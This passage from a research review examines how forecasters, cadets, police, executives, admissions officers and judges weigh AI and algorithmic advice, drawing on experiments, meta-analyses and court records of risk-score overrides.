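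The participants most like government officials gave advice even less weight. Logg and colleagues recruited 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 members of the public. Both groups forecast Tesla's deliveries, sanctions over a cyber attack, and the timing of Britain's formal notice to leave the EU. The public gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's, while the professionals heavily discounted advice whatever its label. When given the algorithm's advice, the public forecast more accurately than the professionals.

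That comparison rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one was poor. It gave sanctions a 12% chance, but they were imposed two days before the deadline. The result is better evidence of how professionals treat advice than of how much this harms their forecasts. It also suggests that the problem is their confidence in their own judgment rather than a particular dislike of machines.

Later reviews support the idea that people respond to signs that advice is good. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering more than 17,000 people. Of the characteristics it examined, only information suggesting that the advice was good independently predicted how much weight people gave it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI by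 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. In other cases, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

If officials follow that pattern, they would accept a model's forecast of river height more readily than its forecast of which tenant will fall behind on the rent. People also stated a stronger preference for AI than their behavior showed, so a survey of ministers' attitudes would probably exaggerate how much they use it.

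### A company's AI and a personal AI

By 2026, many leaders could consult more than one AI. A mayor, for example, might ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a forecast from the city's own system. To study this, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 participants on a university course play city managers. Participants forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme, received advice labelled as coming from the organisation's AI, a personal AI or a human expert, and then made a final forecast. The researchers had written the advice figures in advance, so participants were responding to labelled numbers rather than live systems.

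When participants saw advice from only one source, they gave a weight of 0.65 to the organisation's AI, 0.55 to the personal AI and 0.55 to the human expert. These estimates are too imprecise to rank the sources, which also came with different tasks. A second way of averaging the same rounds gives 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, in the same order. The first method counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the participant's first forecast, so people apparently moved a larger share of the way towards the advice in those rounds.

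When participants saw forecasts from both AIs, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the organisation's AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first forecast. The two AIs' combined weight of 0.65 was the same as the organisation's AI had when it appeared alone, so adding the personal AI seems to have reduced the weight on the organisation's AI and not the weight participants gave their own forecasts. A city that pays for a more accurate system may therefore benefit less than it expects if the mayor also consults a less accurate one.

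Across the eight rounds that tested these combinations, the average forecast error fell from 69.4 before the advice to 45.6 after it. Liu and Sinchaisri had no group that revised its forecasts without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

They also tried adjusting the organisation's AI to offset the personal AI's error. Suppose the true figure is 500 and the personal AI says 560. If the organisation's AI says 440, a person who averages the two gets 500. But participants didn't simply average them. With the weights above, someone whose first forecast was 400 would end at about 460, mostly because of their own low guess. In the experiment, the adjustment reduced the average error from 30.3 to 24.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

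The tactic would also be bad for a public forecaster, because anyone who saw only the organisation's advice would get a deliberately wrong figure. In Liu and Sinchaisri's theory, an adviser who doesn't know whether the person will ask the other AI can't choose a single adjustment that removes the error in both cases.

People don't always consult an AI that is available to them. In ten rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code, and in 20% with a ten-character code and the shortest time limit. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it. The rounds always came in the same order, so fatigue may explain part of the decline, but an extra login could similarly keep many people from consulting a forecast.

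### Help from a bad assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people a language-model assistant they could question and asked them to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including migrant arrivals by sea and commercial flights worldwide. Two groups used GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best models. The researchers instructed it to reason like a superforecaster for one group, and to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often such things normally happen) for the other. A control group used an older, weaker model that was instructed not to give forecasts.

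The errors below are scaled to be comparable across the six questions, and lower is better. One question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, distorted the results, so the table also shows errors without it.

| | Control | Superforecaster assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual error, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average individual error, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
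| Error of the group's median forecast, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Error of the group's median forecast, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Both assistants, even the one built to mislead, made individuals more accurate than the control group. The misleading assistant's own forecasts were very poor. When the researchers asked it directly, it overestimated migrant arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the other assistant. It also overestimated the number of flights by 46%, yet its users had the smallest errors on that question, so they cannot all have copied its forecast.

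Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people gained from discussing numbers with a capable model. A rough figure may also have kept some of them from guessing wildly at quantities they knew nothing about. This would help a newcomer more than an official who has monitored the same river for twenty years, although the experiment found no difference in benefit between more and less skilled forecasters.

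On the Bitcoin question, many people may have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and the overconfident assistant happened to push its users towards higher answers, which were more accurate. Without that question, the superforecaster assistant reduced individual errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the question only after seeing the data, so the ranking of the two assistants needs another test.

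The last row of the table matters most to an organisation. Without the Bitcoin question, users of the overconfident assistant were individually more accurate on average than people in the control group, but their median forecast was much worse than the control group's. The median of independent guesses removes much of the error because some guesses are too high and others too low, but people who consult the same biased assistant tend to err in the same direction. A minister who polls ten advisers who have all asked the same chatbot therefore gets far fewer than ten independent opinions. The pattern reverses when all six questions are included, so the experiment shows only that this can happen, not that it usually does.

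The experiment also can't say whether a bad assistant is better than none, because the control group had an assistant too.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers to factual questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the longer answers were no more accurate. The questions had known answers, so the evidence on forecasts is indirect. But a two-page explanation of why a river will flood could make an official more confident in the forecast than "60%" alone would, even if the extra text added no information.

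### Why people and AI fall short of the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If people knew when to believe a model and when to overrule it, the two together would do better than either alone.

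When people alone outperformed the AI, people working with the AI did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. But when the AI alone was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same design and in which the AI was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

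In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, a person makes the final decision. The accuracy of the person and AI together is then the AI's accuracy, plus the AI errors that the person corrects, minus the correct AI answers that the person overturns. For every 100 hotel reviews, participants overturned correct answers four more times than they corrected errors. In the bird task, they corrected errors 17 more times per 100 cases than they overturned correct answers.

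A person who accepts every answer an AI gives is exactly as accurate as the AI, so blind deference cannot make the two together less accurate than the AI alone. When they are less accurate, it is because people overruled the AI in the wrong cases. The same people may also have accepted many of its errors. Better judgement about when to overrule the AI would have fixed both problems, but telling people to trust it less in general would probably have reduced accuracy further.

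The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because researchers identify the better partner only after seeing the scores, while a minister has to choose beforehand. It also leaves out reasons other than accuracy for keeping a person in charge.

Newer models haven't changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and had covered 420 papers by October. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The researchers' checks of the agents' work were also small, but the results agree with the earlier review, which is reassuring because the two covered almost entirely different experiments.

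So when officials who forecast less well than the model adjust its forecast, the result is usually better than their own forecast but worse than the model's. The exception is an official who knows something the model doesn't, such as that a dam gate has jammed. Few of these experiments gave people private information like this.

### Which remedies work

Designers have mostly tried to help people use AI advice better by changing what appears on the screen. In the 2024 review, showing the AI's confidence alongside its answer made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. That average may combine cases where it helped with cases where it didn't, because a confidence figure helps only if it matches how often the AI is right. Steyvers and colleagues had more success when they rewrote explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's beliefs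 about the model's accuracy were then closer to its actual accuracy.

The 2024 review found no significant benefit from explanations, but in the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more when its answers included explanations. This finding comes from comparing different experiments, so other differences between them could explain it. An explanation that persuades people whether or not the answer is right would reduce under-trust but increase over-trust.

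The effect of asking people for their own estimate before showing them the advice is harder to judge, because the standard experiment asks everyone for one and so has no comparison group. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this step as one of several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. As a group, these methods reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing an explanation. People liked the most effective methods least, so staff who can switch the step off may do so. Making a first estimate may also strengthen people's attachment to their own view. That risk is worth taking when the model is weak, but less so when it is much better than its users.

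In Dietvorst's experiments, seeing a model's forecasts beside the actual outcomes, one at a time, led many participants to abandon the model even though it forecast better than they did. An organisation that circulates a report on each false alarm could produce the same reaction. A table of average errors for the model and for the staff who would replace it would show which is more accurate, a comparison participants did not reliably draw from individual results.

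People are more willing to use a model if they have some control over it. In three studies with paid forecasting tasks, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews related evidence that people make fewer later adjustments if they can help choose the model or its settings. They often avoid the worst model, though they don't always pick the best. Allowing small adjustments does little harm to accuracy if the model is good, but it also does little to correct a model that is badly wrong. For example, an official limited to a change of five percentage points could raise a flood forecast of 5% only to 10%, even if the river had already covered the road.

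People also pay more attention to advice they get less often. In an experiment on predicting risk, *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found that participants responded much more to an algorithm that advised them on only some predictions than to one that advised them on all of them. This happened even when the researchers chose those predictions at random, so better timing can't be the only explanation. The extra attention helps only if the advice is reliable, and a model that issued warnings only for once-in-a-century floods would get the most attention for some of its least reliable forecasts.

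Dividing the work differently may be the most promising change. In the 2026 update, combinations did better, even compared with the stronger partner working alone, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the river district, the model would forecast the water level and the official would work out which families have no car, so neither would overrule the other.

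### What changes with repeated use

Most experiments observe people during their first hour with a system, but an official may use one every day for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they gain experience.

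Trust in a forecasting system can change in different directions. People may check its output less and less, which is growing automation bias. They may tire of alarms and start ignoring them, or they may learn when the system is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which early mistakes made people sceptical for some time afterwards. A model's first season could therefore affect its influence for years, and good luck in that season would mislead people as much as bad luck.

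People can also come to use an algorithm more with experience, even without proof that its advice is good. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants initially adopted investment advice from a human (56%) and an algorithm (58%) at almost the same rate. By the seventh day, the adoption rate was 16 percentage points higher for the algorithm than for the human. The participants came from an online work platform and may have been unusually comfortable with technology, but the result shows that a single-session experiment can miss a large change.

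Wang and Baiocchi separate the effects that a trial should measure. Suppose officials make the right call on 70% of days without a model, 80% on the first day they have one, and 75% after a year of daily use. The immediate effect is a gain of 10 points, which is all a one-day experiment would measure. The effect of habit is a loss of 5 points, leaving an overall gain of 5. If the model then goes offline and the experienced users make the right call on only 62% of days, they do 8 points worse than officials who never had it.

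Many trials show each person the AI's advice on a random selection of cases and hide it on the rest. If using the AI has already changed how someone works, their decisions on the cases without advice no longer show what they would have done had they never used it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people the AI for the whole trial, giving others no access, and starting or stopping access at different times for the rest.

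### From estimates to decisions

Most of these experiments measured changes in people's estimates rather than decisions to act early. A changed estimate matters to a district only if it crosses the threshold for acting. Suppose an official will order an evacuation if they estimate the risk to be at least 20%. Their first estimate is 10%, and the model's is 60%. If they give the model a weight of 0.3, their estimate rises to 25% and they order the evacuation, but with a weight of 0.1 it rises to only 15% and they don't. Had they started at 30%, they would have ordered the evacuation whatever weight they gave the model. Average weights therefore can't show how often a forecast would change what leaders do. Researchers would also need to know leaders' initial estimates and their thresholds for acting, which depend partly on how much acting costs.

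Participants also had little at stake, and their mistakes harmed nobody else. Dietvorst's participants could earn an extra $10, Logg's entered a raffle for $10 or an iPad, and Liu and Sinchaisri's were completing coursework. Higher stakes might make people check the evidence more carefully, or make them stick with whichever choice is easier to defend. These experiments can't show which would happen.

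The experiments treated high and low errors as equally bad, which they aren't in a flood. Outside the lab, the public may judge a mayor's mistake differently depending on whether the mayor followed the model or overruled it. Participants worked alone, with no adviser to question the forecast, no colleague to share the blame and usually no chance to wait for an updated forecast.

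## Experiments with officers, officials and executives

When experimenters gave AI advice to cadets, police officers and admissions staff, most kept to their own judgement, while senior executives tended to favour the AI's advice. None of these experiments gave leaders a real forecast and recorded whether they acted sooner, but they test whether people trained or paid to make decisions behave like laboratory volunteers. The national security staff recruited by Logg and colleagues relied less on the algorithm's advice than the public did.

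### The general public as a baseline

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to identify it as friendly or hostile. Participants practised on five aircraft and learned their results. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more, some with a feature completely hidden. After most answers, a supposed AI or human analyst recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the analyst as either extensively tested or still being tested, and made its advice right or wrong at random.

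People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If leaders follow the same pattern, an official with some experience of AI may rely on a model more than a novice or an expert would.

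The curve is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks, because changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Among participants who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn also counted the changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% of these changes as AI background increased, which is better evidence that knowledge helps. But few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. The researchers also didn't assign participants' knowledge of AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways.

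Participants who had identified every practice aircraft changed their answer after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had identified none. That is sensible, since people who know they are bad at a task have more reason to take advice.

### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The rates for following wrong advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

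| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it, adjusted for skill and other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| General trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning it matched the adviser's reliability more closely. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference among comparable members of the public.

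But the public group was worse at the task. It identified 52% of the aircraft, when guessing would identify half, and someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to defend a first answer against a well-tested system. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but practice on five aircraft gives only a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, when many more people had used AI chatbots.

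Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of all trials. They infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to accept good advice. This result is doubtful. The AI was right in only about half the trials, so the cadets' rate of 44% means they kept their first answer in nearly nine out of ten trials with correct advice. In most of those trials, they had probably identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change. The count seems to include these cases as rejections, so it can't show how much the cadets under-trusted the AI.

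The cadets were also about 22 years old, had yet to command anyone, and had seconds to decide with no staff to consult. More importantly, they were identifying an aircraft from a picture that contained the answer. An official who reads on Monday that a flood is likely on Thursday has nothing comparable to check the forecast against. The official's position is closer to the harder rounds, which hid a feature of the aircraft. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in those rounds, so officials might defer to a forecast more than cadets defer to an aircraft identification.

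The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice. It could not show whether a cadet would stop looking for hostile aircraft because the system had raised no alarm, as an official might stop checking the river gauge because no flood was forecast.

### Advice that fits what officials already think

Selten (2021) tested 124 police officers for *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms*, a master's thesis written during an internship with the Dutch police. The officers decided which area to close off after a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing, with advice from a mock algorithm based on one that the police were developing. They tended to follow the algorithm when it agreed with their professional judgement, and did not defer to it automatically. Explaining how it had reached its advice made little difference.

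Selten calls this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. But an unbiased officer would also follow advice more often when it matched what they knew about the neighbourhood. To show bias, an experiment has to change something that should not affect the decision and test whether it does.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose work Selten built on, ran experiments in the Netherlands in which participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference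 whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

Those participants were ordinary citizens. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later repeated the design with Dutch civil servants and again found no general automation bias, but this time they did not find the stereotyped pattern. They ran that study soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped the authorities wrongly accuse families of childcare benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence that officials follow advice selectively is therefore weaker than the evidence that citizens do.

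If leaders do follow forecasts selectively, this weakens the claim that forecasts make them act earlier more than the claim that they trust forecasts too much. In the earlier example, a model calls floods correctly 85% of the time and an official does so 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, so they agree in 64% of cases. An official who follows the model only when it agrees with them will seem to use it most of the time, but it will only make them more confident in decisions they have already made. They will still be right only 70% of the time and will never act earlier because of the forecast.

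### Executives and an AI that recommends investing

In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior executives a written scenario about investing in research and development. The executives trusted advice from an AI more than advice from a person. The AI's involvement also influenced their choices and led them to rate the decision more highly. Keding and Meissner attribute this partly to greater trust in the adviser and partly to a belief that the process was more structured.

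The researchers call this overreliance, but the experiment can't establish that. The investments were part of a written scenario and made or lost no money, so there is no way to tell whether the executives would have done better to trust the AI less. The more worrying finding is that the executives responded to how structured the process seemed, since a model can follow an orderly method and still produce a bad forecast.

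The averages also hide large differences between executives. In a related study, Meissner and Keding told 140 senior US executives that an AI system had recommended investing in a new technology, and asked how likely they were to invest and how much. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Same AI Advice Prompts Executives to Make Entirely Different Choices* (2021), some invested up to 18% more than others on the same advice, depending on how they usually made decisions. "Skeptics" preferred to keep control and did not follow the recommendation, "interactors" weighed it against their own view, and "delegators" largely left the decision to the AI. Some of that 18% difference may not be due to AI, because bold executives would probably invest more whoever advised them.

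Critics of AI forecasting have the delegators in mind. Meissner and Keding say these executives treat the AI's recommendation as a personal insurance policy in case the investment fails. The Canadian judges and lawyers mentioned earlier had a similar motive for using risk-assessment tools. More accurate information about the model would do little to change delegators' behaviour. A board could do more by holding executives responsible for the decision whether or not they followed the AI.

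The executives welcomed AI advice, while the police officers and cadets were more guarded. They may have been more guarded because they could compare the advice with something of their own, such as experience of the streets or a clear view of the aircraft. An executive reading about an invented investment has much less to compare it with. If that is the reason, leaders will be most inclined to defer to AI on unfamiliar subjects, where they are also least able to notice that a forecast is wrong. The experiments' tasks and measures differ too much to settle the question.

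### A randomised score in college admissions

The strongest evidence on professionals making real decisions comes from a selective US university. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications during the 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers built two models that predicted whether the university would admit an applicant and gave each applicant a score from 1 to 10. The models used the same method and were about equally accurate, but one was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two.

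The two models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, with an average difference of about one and a half points across all applicants. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw, without telling them which model had produced it. Some applicants therefore had a higher score on their file by chance. If officers were deferring to the scores, the university should have admitted those applicants at a higher rate.

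About 4.4% of applicants were admitted when officers saw the higher of the two scores, and 4.0% when they saw the lower. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). It also did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores, though it should have if officers were following the scores closely.

Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. The university admitted very few of these applicants, so even an effect that small could matter. The experiment can't rule out an increase from 4% to 5%, for example, which would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. It does show that officers didn't simply do what the score suggested.

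Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the officers may have ignored the scores, or may have used them while recognising that a difference of one or two points meant little. Either could be reasonable, because the models predicted the admissions office's own decisions from only part of the file, without the recommendation letters. An officer who had read everything had little to learn from the score. A flood model can add more, because it draws on rainfall and terrain data that an official could not assess alone.

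The university also told its officers to treat the score as a rough guide to which applications needed attention, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically. Officials have no such discretion under a humanitarian trigger. If the trigger is 70% and two equally accurate flood models give chances of 68% and 72%, whether families receive help depends on which model the agency bought. Officials with discretion could ignore that arbitrary difference, but they could also fail to act on a forecast when they should.

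### Does training reduce over-trust?

The West Point results suggest that training may help. Cadets learn about AI and about making decisions under pressure, and they followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable members of the public. But West Point also selects its students, and its training was not randomly assigned. If learning about AI had protected the cadets, people in the combined sample with more AI background should also have followed wrong advice less often. Kahn and colleagues found no clear sign of this after accounting for which group people belonged to. The cadets' advantage may have come from their skill at the task, their motivation, or their expectation that they would use such systems in combat.

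The nine-country survey also raises the possibility that a little training makes matters worse, by moving people from the cautious end of the curve towards its peak. A half-day course for ministers might teach them what AI can do without giving them enough practice to recognise when it fails. The survey cannot confirm this, because it compared different people and did not follow anyone as they learned.

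People who know a system well can still trust it too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016. He wrote that he ended up "blowing by exits because I was immersed in emails or calls", and added that he did not recommend this. The paper also concludes from case studies of aircraft that a poor interface can mislead even highly trained pilots.

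The same case studies suggest that an organisation's rules matter as well as its training. The US Army's approach to its Patriot missile system favoured the automation, while the Navy's approach to its AEGIS combat system favoured the crew's judgement. Horowitz and Kahn partly attribute two Patriot accidents in 2003, which killed three people, to a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the AEGIS system's correct identification of it as civilian. Trusting automation too much or too little can therefore kill people, but the two systems do different jobs, so we can't tell from these cases which policy is safer.

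Good training would also teach people when to defer. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who are told to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to manage over-reliance because they can test systems thoroughly, write rules for their use and drill the people who use them. Few governments have as much control over how ministers read their briefings.

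The need for training may grow as models improve. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people missed more of an automated system's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The more accurate system can still lead to fewer bad decisions overall. If a model is wrong once in 100 cases and its users miss nine out of ten of its errors, about one bad decision in 100 gets through. If a model is wrong ten times in 100 and its users miss half its errors, five get through. But users of the better model will have had little practice at catching errors, so an organisation may need to provide it, for example by putting known mistakes into exercises.

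### What people say about trust and what they do

What leaders say about their trust in AI is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. The cadets and comparable members of the public had almost the same average score for trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59, but the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often. In the combined sample, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found no clear link between a person's trust score and their tendency to follow wrong advice.

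One reason is that the score combined answers to seven different statements, including that AI is exciting, that it is sinister and that organisations use it unethically. A person can find AI exciting and still check its answers. The statement most relevant to reliance was that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Among the public, more people agreed than disagreed, by 27 percentage points, while among cadets more disagreed than agreed, by 7 points. That difference matches how the groups behaved, but the combined score does not show it, partly because cadets were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits.

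Stated trust was a better guide to behavior in the larger survey, where people who reported more trust generally changed their answers more often after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with below-average trust responded about equally to a tested and an untested AI, while those with above-average trust followed the tested one substantially more. People may therefore need some general trust in AI before they pay attention to evidence about a particular system.

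Asking leaders how much they trust a forecast could not show whether they trust it too much, even if they answered honestly and precisely, because that also depends on how accurate the forecast is. A city could find out by recording the mayor's own estimate before the forecast arrives, then the forecast, the decision and what the river did.

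## Records of deployed systems

Courts, child welfare offices and schools have used risk scores for years and have records of what staff did after seeing them. In one large American court, most judges made less accurate decisions when they overrode the score. Staff at a child abuse hotline caught many incorrect scores caused by a computer fault. Wisconsin's schools had accurate warnings about which pupils might drop out, but graduation rates did not clearly improve.

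### What an override can mean

An override is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. Suppose a judge releases a defendant before trial despite a score-based recommendation to detain him. The judge may know something the score omits, such as that the defendant has just begun treatment for the addiction behind his earlier arrests, or may simply have liked his manner. The file records the same release in both cases, so counting overrides can't establish whether judges trust the score too little.

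Outcomes are a better test, but courts see only some of them. Suppose 100 defendants score high enough for a detention recommendation, a judge releases 40 of them anyway, and 12 of the 40 miss a court date or commit a new crime. If half of the 60 detained defendants would have done the same, the judge released the safer group. If only a fifth would have, the judge released the riskier group. Nobody can observe which is true, because the 60 were in jail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

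A trial can show judges the risk score in some cases, chosen at random, and hide it in the rest. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked out what such a trial can measure. Suppose judges release 75 of every 100 defendants in both groups. Without the score, 15 of those released reoffend and 60 do not. With it, 12 reoffend and 63 do not, so judges make three fewer mistaken releases. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain the same number of people who would not reoffend if released, so judges with the score must be needlessly detaining three fewer of them. Mistakes therefore fall by six in total, although nobody knows how many of the 25 detained defendants in each group would have reoffended.

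The other way relies on the fact that many courts assign judges to cases more or less by chance. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 80%, the algorithm releases the 80% with the lowest scores. The judge will have detained some of those people, so there is no record of how they would have behaved if released. But other judges drew similar cases and released nearly everybody with such scores, so their cases can be used to estimate it. Holding the release rate fixed separates skill from leniency. A judge who overrides the score only to jail fewer people will match the algorithm on this test, and one who ranks defendants badly will do worse.

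### How judges use risk scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal courts, nearly all of it American. Most of the tools are simple formulas that add up points for factors such as age and past convictions, and very few use machine learning. Given one defendant who will offend or miss court and one who won't, the scores used before trial rate the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge therefore has good reason to treat such a score as one piece of evidence among several.

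The first randomised field trial with judges took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 bail hearings. In about half of them, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation to impose cash bail or release the defendant without it.

| Recommendation | Judge agreed, score hidden | Judge agreed, score shown |
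|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| All cases | 70% | 76% |

In the trial's own figures, judges who had not seen the recommendation agreed with it 70% of the time. Showing it to them raised agreement by only about six percentage points, so measuring reliance by counting agreements would greatly overestimate the score's influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi instead give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the score when they had it.

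The score changed some decisions, but judges made mistakes at the same rate with it as without it. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judges at anticipating missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble. Part of this may be because the designers set a harsh cut-off, which can lead to poor recommendations even when the score ranks people reasonably well. In cases where the judge did not see the score, it recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge imposed it 25% of the time. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model would have done worse than the judges, but this is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

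Angelova and colleagues found the opposite in 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

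The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a judge's override rate did not indicate skill. The two groups differed in how they used facts outside the score. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings such as a threat to a victim. They also overreacted when another defendant was arrested for serious violence while on release, detaining more low-risk people afterward. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.

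Angelova and colleagues' method estimates the share of skilled judges much more reliably than it identifies them, so a court couldn't use it to let the best judges override the score and make the rest follow it. With 62 judges, a chief judge would know that about six deserved more freedom, but not which six. Teaching all the judges which extra facts predict misconduct looks more practical, although nobody has shown that it works.

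The two studies disagree partly because they test different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as issued, including the harsh cut-off. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate to match each judge's, so they tested only how well it ranked people. A leader buying a forecasting system needs both results, because an agency can fix a bad cut-off quickly but needs a new model to fix a bad ranking.

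### When the judge wants something else

Calling an override a mistake assumes that the person has the same goal the model was designed to serve. This is almost certain for bail decisions in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. When sentencing, judges can also consider how much the defendant is to blame.

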